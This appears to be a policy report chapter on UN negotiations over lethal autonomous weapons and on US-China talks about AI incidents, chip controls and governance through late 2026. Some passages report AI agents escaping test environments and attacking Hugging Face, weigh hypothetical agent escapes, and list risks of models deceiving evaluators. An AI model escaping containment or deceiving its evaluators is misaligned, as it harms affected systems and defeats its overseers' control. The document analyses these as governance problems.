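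At a review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The Biden administration preferred a voluntary code of conduct, as Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on “Killer Robots”* reported, so American opposition to a treaty did not begin with Trump.

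The parties have since moved in small steps. In 2021 they asked the experts to consider "possible measures". In 2023 they asked for the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. In November 2026 they asked for the instrument itself, again without deciding whether it would be binding.

The thirteen years of talks involved less work than their length suggests. The experts met formally for only ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the parties' 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. The three governments that negotiated the 1963 test ban took less than two weeks once they wanted it. The slow schedule therefore partly reflects how little some governments wanted a result.

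The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, but they still agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to depend on them. Armies stand to gain much more from autonomous weapons. For example, a drone that can find its own target can keep going when an enemy jams the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs.

### What the experts agreed and what they cut

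On September 4, 2026, the expert group adopted a report by consensus. It describes lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them, and calls for enough human judgement and control to keep their use lawful. That law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions.

The description depends on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said members had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Scharre and Lamberth had recommended basing bans on purpose because technical details become outdated quickly. The experts' wording is general enough to last, and a manufacturer cannot avoid being covered by claiming a different purpose. But it may also cover defensive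 systems that armies already own, which would give their governments a reason to keep the rules mild.

In the final week, the chair deleted a paragraph that matters more for an arms race. It was probably the one in a December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), that would have required states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Austria's delegate regretted losing a paragraph that covered manufacturing. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", because it implies a treaty, and that "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Even with this paragraph, states could have developed any weapon that had some lawful use.

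### Who resisted, and why

Campaigners mostly blame Russia and the United States. Both were among the states that weakened the September text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The official transcripts fit this account but do not prove it, because the chair named no states when explaining the deletion and Austria attributed late changes only to "a few delegations".

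The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records a September meeting to prepare for the next review conference. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States delegate was more conciliatory, praising the experts' report and asking for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and specialised subgroups. Two months later, the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

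Türkiye has attracted less attention, although it rejected a treaty more explicitly than the United States did in September. Its delegate said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should limit legitimate research, development and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data. India also asked that future rules not impede research. China said only that it wanted a mandate everyone could accept. In 2021, China had supported new law on the use of autonomous weapons but not on their development or production.

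These governments have reasons beyond self-interest for their position. If an autonomous weapon identifies targets more accurately than a frightened soldier does, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. The technology is also changing fast, and a country with a hostile neighbour faces risks that Austria or New Zealand does not. The claim that existing law is sufficient is less persuasive, because a state that means to obey that law would lose little by restating it in a protocol. The objection to "shall" suggests that some governments want to keep deciding for themselves what the law requires when they use these weapons.

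### The mandate of November 2026

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. More countries have shown weaker forms of support. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in principle, and 163 voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October.

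Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations refused the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate", which was probably the original word and became "develop" when it was translated into French and back.

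Nakamitsu told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. But the parties will again have to decide by consensus, so in 2028 one government could refuse binding rules and leave the others to choose between voluntary guidelines and no agreement.

### What a majority can do without the main powers

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no country has a veto there. The table shows four votes on autonomous weapons. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) and *UN* (2025). The figures for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

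| Vote | In favour | Against | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) says the General Assembly held the October vote. The International Committee of the Red Cross specifies that it took place in the First Committee, where the same countries consider disarmament resolutions before they go to the full Assembly.

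Support stayed high as the resolutions became more demanding, rising from 152 votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024 before slipping to 163. The Assembly asked only for governments' views in 2023 and mentioned future negotiations in 2025, and the 2026 text called for them. Over the same period, the United States joined the opponents. China abstained in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and again in 2025.

The United States also changed its vote on a broader resolution about AI in the military, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. It said the resolution risked leading to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution's main practical result was three days of informal talks.

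Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but a majority could use the Assembly to start treaty negotiations. A majority did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them a nuclear power. Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for the 1997 landmine treaty. That treaty helped reduce the trade in landmines to almost nothing, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia. Poland also abstained on that year's autonomous weapons resolution.

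Stop Killer Robots points to another possibility, within the convention itself. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counts would be enough. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend and argue that they still had a veto.

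Some supporters of a treaty hesitate to move the talks outside the convention. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate but warned in September that moving them would deepen divisions. A treaty without the main military powers could still make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to buy, but it would do little to ease those powers' fear of one another, which drives the arms race.

### Voluntary promises

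The main powers have not stayed united on voluntary commitments either. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. These texts impose no legal duties, so fear of being bound by a treaty cannot fully explain the refusals.

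The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They undertake to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, most of which a careful military would want to do anyway. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, which limits how much it can calm the rivalry between the great powers.

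The clearest position the United States and China share is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this in November 2024, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither conceded much, because neither has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war.

Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may still reject terms set by others. In December 2025, the General Assembly called for human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although the three Western powers had already said that they would keep humans in control. They may have objected to its call for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or to its breadth, since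 it also covered communications.

### The Trump–Xi understanding

Trump and Xi discussed a wider principle in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described it to CNBC on November 20, while American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of what they agreed, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

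Under the narrower version, a general could order an offensive and then release a thousand drones that choose their own targets, because a human launched the operation. The broader version would require a person to take part in every decision to strike, which is much stricter than anything the United States has supported in Geneva. The United States therefore seems more likely to have meant the narrower version.

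VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Chinese officials so far have no text to honour, and nobody can check which version Xi accepted. A treasury secretary's television interview is weaker evidence than the matching written accounts of 2024.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. Liao supports the principle of human involvement but wants clear limits defining which decisions must stay with people. Without such limits, commanders under pressure could come to approve whatever the AI recommends. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to judge each of a hundred suggested targets may not really be making the decisions, despite being involved in each one.

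### Weapons in use and on order

Sources disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. Stop Killer Robots says that armies are deploying them, for example in Ukraine. KPBS describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, still controlled remotely by people. The Los Angeles Times cites activists who say that drones have struck targets independently in some cases but not yet on a wide scale. Outsiders often cannot tell, because the same drone can attack with or without a human's approval, depending on its software.

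According to UN figures cited by KPBS, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. People controlled most of these drones, so the figure does not measure the harm from autonomy, but it shows how widely armed groups now use machines that a software change could make more autonomous. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some autonomous weapons, so governments could not control them by watching a few large factories.

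In 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, a programme launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones and other autonomous systems. Such programmes give officials and suppliers an interest in autonomous weapons, so a later agreement would have to overcome their resistance as well as distrust of China and Russia. The transfer does not prove that the United States will let machines choose targets without human approval.

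### Why rules on use may not slow the race

Like other red lines, even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of the race to build frontier AI unaffected. No company would have to cancel a training run, and armed forces would still want the strongest models for other purposes. Bessent said that the understanding with Xi would not affect competition for AI supremacy and that American companies had to keep their lead. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry described the planned instrument as one to regulate the *use* of autonomous weapons.

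A rule that a human must approve each strike could increase demand for AI. If an officer's approval is the slowest step in an attack, an army gains from software that finds targets faster and presents them more clearly.

Supporters of modest rules reply that such rules build the trust that more ambitious agreements will need. The American delegate made a version of this argument in September, when proposing that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. A promise creates less trust if a state that secretly meant to race would be likely to make it too. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing will hold back on frontier AI. If a restrained China would certainly promise to keep humans involved in major operations, and a racing China would do so nine times in ten, the promise raises Washington's estimate only to about 43%. If Beijing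 instead opened a large data centre to inspectors, which a restrained China would certainly do and a racing China would do only one time in three, the estimate would rise to 67%. Only the second estimate is above 53%, the level at which care became the better choice in one version of the earlier two-developer race.

Keeping a promise can also build trust over time, but only if the other side can see that it was kept. A country can count another's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images don't show whether an officer approved a drone strike. Even if both armies kept to the Shenzhen understanding for ten years, neither would have much evidence that the other had.

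Regular contact between officials may do more good than the promises they make. The experts in Geneva needed years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and negotiators on frontier AI will have similar arguments over what counts as superintelligence or dangerous research. Officials who have already worked through such definitions together could start further ahead. The Cold War hotline offers some support for this, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it in June 1963 and signed the test ban less than two months later. But both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments into wanting them.

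## US–China and UN talks on AI development

Governments started discussing autonomous weapons long before they discussed how companies develop AI. By early December 2026, the United States and China had promised to keep talking and to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on training, research or the pace of progress.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as mostly "setting up the table". The two countries did not hold a second round for more than two years.

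Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described it differently. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. The two governments could adopt such a protocol without agreeing to anything about how their own companies build AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who wanted the two countries to promote AI's development as well as its governance.

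The new talks began in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held them under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led them, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. This arrangement puts AI on the agenda of regular meetings between senior officials, but it means that tariff disputes could disrupt the AI talks. China suspended military and climate talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

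Later that month Xi visited Washington, where the two leaders agreed to set up the incident channel and hold another round of talks in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that both governments described these results in similar terms. However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry still called it "AI" in its account.

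The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Exchanging practices does not oblige either country to adopt them, and Bessent said in the same speech that the two countries would go on competing.

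The Shenzhen summit on November 19 added little on AI development. Apart from the unwritten understanding on military decisions, the clearest result was a general statement of purpose. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a joint statement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts.

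Officials had set the next round of AI talks for November 27, according to UDN. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Trump and Xi are likely to meet at the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15. This would be their fourth meeting since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

### What the incident channel lacks

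Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials also have not said what happens after an alert.

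The threshold for alerts is hard to choose. Suppose AI agents in one country escape their test environments 200 times a year, and two escapes endanger the other country. If the government reports every escape, 99 out of 100 alerts will involve no danger to the other country, and the officials who receive them may stop paying attention. If it reports only grave cases, somebody has to judge within hours whether a case is grave. That person's government may prefer silence, because an alert reveals that a leading company lost control of a model and gives some idea of what the model can do.

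Governments also depend on companies to report incidents to them. In July, OpenAI did not notice that its agents had escaped until after they had attacked Hugging Face. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both deadlines are too long for a hotline, since a swarm of agents could do serious damage in an afternoon.

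A government planning an attack would be unlikely to warn its target, so an alert about a runaway agent is some evidence of an accident if it arrives before the victim notices anything. An alert sent after the damage is done is weaker evidence, because a government that attacked deliberately could send the same message.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary.

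Even a perfect communication channel would not reduce each country's incentive to build stronger AI. It could be very valuable in keeping an accident from starting a war, but it would not stop a company from training the model that caused the accident.

### The American position

Trump argues that whoever leads in AI wins and that regulation would let China catch up. Before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A day earlier, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had told the same gathering that the lack of global governance was an enormous risk.

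The American argument has some merit, because an equal cap on computing power would take more from American developers than from Chinese ones. But it depends on the assumption that the lead is valuable in itself. If the main danger is losing control of a model, a larger lead helps only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety, and Trump has not said when the United States would do that.

Trump has been more open to moderate rules at home. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. On September 29, he presented the voluntary White House accord, whose terms could later become law, and mentioned a possible ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, Hindustan Times reported. In Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

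The accord got its first deadlines on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to set up an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet every deadline without slowing down, because the commitments concern how carefully it works.

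Trump objects most to rules from outside the country, which leaves room for a deal in which the United States and China each pass a similar law and tell each other how they enforce it. These laws could cover what developers must do before they release a system, a subject Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). This would go modestly further than exchanging good practices, because companies would have to comply.

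### The Chinese position

The public record is a little less definite than David Sacks's claim that China has already refused to slow down. When a reporter asked about Amodei's first essay on pacing, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, the Associated Press reported. In an interview with The Indian Express, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao interpreted this as a response to Amodei's portrayal of China as a threat, since the ministry took no position on any particular way of pacing. Amodei had paired his proposed slowdown with tighter chip controls, and few governments would welcome a safety plan that also aimed to keep them behind. Still, no Chinese official has publicly offered to slow down on other terms.

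Chinese authorities worry about many of the same dangers as American companies do. A national standards committee has published an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, which lists recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments as risks. It calls for developers to check safety during training. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI from Anthropic and OpenAI could help attackers exploit flaws in China's critical infrastructure. Chen's warning could support either cooperation or a faster Chinese programme.

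The framework is guidance. Zhao explains that China's binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms, and some companies must pass a security assessment before launch. No outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a company while it trains a model. A company that only publishes a model's weights may not count as offering a service at all. This is a large gap because Chinese developers release most of their best models that way.

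China prefers to discuss AI in broad international bodies rather than in groups of rich countries. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 29 founding members, probably China and the 28 partner countries, mostly from the global south, reported by Asia Times (2026). Xi has also asked the BRICS group of emerging economies to speed up work on a global governance framework and to create an open-source AI community. These plans promise poorer countries a share of the technology and win users for Chinese models, but none would require a Chinese company to reduce its AI training.

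According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China has not published a clear agenda for its talks with Washington, which lets the United States suggest most of the topics. One condition that Chinese supporters of cooperation set is that exchanges on incidents and testing must go both ways, without China having to follow a compliance system that Washington designed alone.

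### Chips as a bargaining tool

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls give it something to trade, because Chinese developers need better chips more than anything else. A million Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100, would increase China's computing power by more than a third, if ChinaTalk's estimate that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s is right. The United States could release 50,000 H200s a month in return for restraint that it could verify, and stop if China broke the agreement. But it couldn't take back the chips it had already delivered, and two months' supply would be enough to train a frontier model by Barnett's estimate.

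Many American analysts reject any exchange of chips for safety promises, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips. Yet the export controls are negotiable in practice, although so far the United States has eased them in return for money and minerals rather than safety promises. In November 2025 it suspended a rule aimed at subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, while China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

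Beijing sees US export controls as a reason to doubt American motives. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on December 1 that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". Congress may make this assurance harder to believe. According to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*, lawmakers plan to use this year's defence bill to tighten oversight of chip licences, track licensed chips and close the loophole that lets Chinese companies use restricted chips through cloud services.

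Some of these measures resemble those an agreement would need. If the United States alone tracks chips to hold China back, Chinese engineers will look for ways to defeat the tracking. The same tracking could reassure both sides if they had agreed to it and could both read the results.

An offer of American chips will also give the US less leverage once China can make enough good ones itself. That will probably take years, because Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Asia Times reports a Chinese consensus that more restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

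### The dispute over copying models

The two governments also disagree about copying models through distillation. The Next Web reported that on September 8, about two weeks before Xi came to Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China responded by accusing the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

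Both sides have a point. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The American complaint is also about the methods used. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account might look like it belonged to an ordinary busy customer.

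Better protection against copying would strengthen the American position in a negotiation. If IFP is right that distillation roughly halves the American lead, blocking it would leave China further behind and give Beijing more to gain from a deal that included some legal access to American models. But a promise to stop copying would be hard to check, because the evidence is in the American company's customer records and the Chinese company's training data. Accusations that neither side could settle would make it harder to start talks on testing, in which each country would have to tell the other how it examines its best models.

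Under a shared limit on AI capability, distillation would matter less to security because copying could not take a company past the limit. American companies would still lose customers to cheaper copies, so they would probably want protection from copying in any agreement they supported.

### Summits, a convention and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to set common rules through larger bodies, but either the United States or China has usually stayed out. The table shows the position each country took.

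| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel, 2026 | Against | In favour |
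| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Outside | Founder |
| Pax Silica declaration, 2026 | Signed | Outside |

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 with a focus on the dangers of frontier AI. In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the European Union went further and planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. They meant to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that meeting was mostly about investment and access and produced no thresholds. US Vice President JD Vance warned there against excessive regulation. In February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. The United States and China could both sign it because it was voluntary and contained nothing that would slow a company down.

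The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only treaty in the table. Its convention on AI requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, and countries outside Europe may join. It takes effect once five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The United States signed under Biden but isn't bound until it ratifies, which is unlikely under Trump. The convention exempts national security. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, so it would barely affect a company training a new frontier model.

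The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They summarise research on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside their remit. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments, companies and researchers together for yearly discussions but cannot adopt binding rules. Its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

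The UN's scientific panel on AI may be useful even though it cannot give orders. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that groups are much better at avoiding a shared danger when they know roughly where it begins, and an assessment written jointly by Chinese and American scientists would be harder for either government to dismiss. But the assessment would need evidence that companies now keep private, and the panel has no power to make them share it.

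The competing alliances deal mainly with supply and access. On November 15, the United States and nine other countries signed a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, which make the most important chips and chipmaking machines, are not listed as signatories. India also signed, although it belongs to BRICS. Countries in its position could one day help connect the two camps.

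### Whether the declarations changed anything

The summits affected how governments and companies test models. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and in late 2024 the two institutes tested some Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release. Most of the companies that made promises in Seoul later published safety frameworks. The summits may not have caused all of this, because Britain had set up a task force to study frontier AI months before Bletchley.

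There is no good evidence that any declaration led a company to cancel or delay a training run, or a state to give up a military project. The companies' pauses in 2026 followed security failures and their own leaders' worries. Governments also changed their positions easily. The United States, for example, signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and signed again in New Delhi, and American companies kept building stronger models throughout.

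The European Union's binding AI Act has affected companies more than summit declarations have, at least on paperwork, because companies that want European customers cannot ignore it. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk to sell in Europe. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for meeting these duties, while Meta refused. The Act still sets no upper limit on what companies may train.

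### Narrow deals or first steps

Few analysts expect the United States and China to agree on a slowdown soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, and Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, reached similar conclusions before the September summit, though they and Chan all saw room for narrower cooperation. Zhao thinks the most practical subjects are incident alerts, uncontrollable agents and misuse by criminals or hackers, on which neither government gives up any strength by cooperating.

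Others expect more from such talks. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create political space just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) cites analysts who thought the AI channel would matter more in the long run than the tariff truce extended on the same visit. Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier to approve discussions. Talks can also be useful without an agreement. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, though Chinese officials who suspect this is the purpose may say less.

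In January 1998 the United States and China signed an agreement to hold regular talks on safety at sea. Their officials met under it again in Shanghai in November 2026 and were still discussing how to avoid unsafe encounters. China has suspended the talks at times of tension, and in nearly 29 years they have led to no limits on either navy. The two militaries are now working on a separate memorandum to prevent accidents, but The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

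The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel but have not started negotiating limits on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, began negotiating limits on long-range missiles in 1969. The same talks produced a September 1971 agreement to notify each other of any nuclear accident that might start a war, and the two countries signed their first missile limits eight months later.
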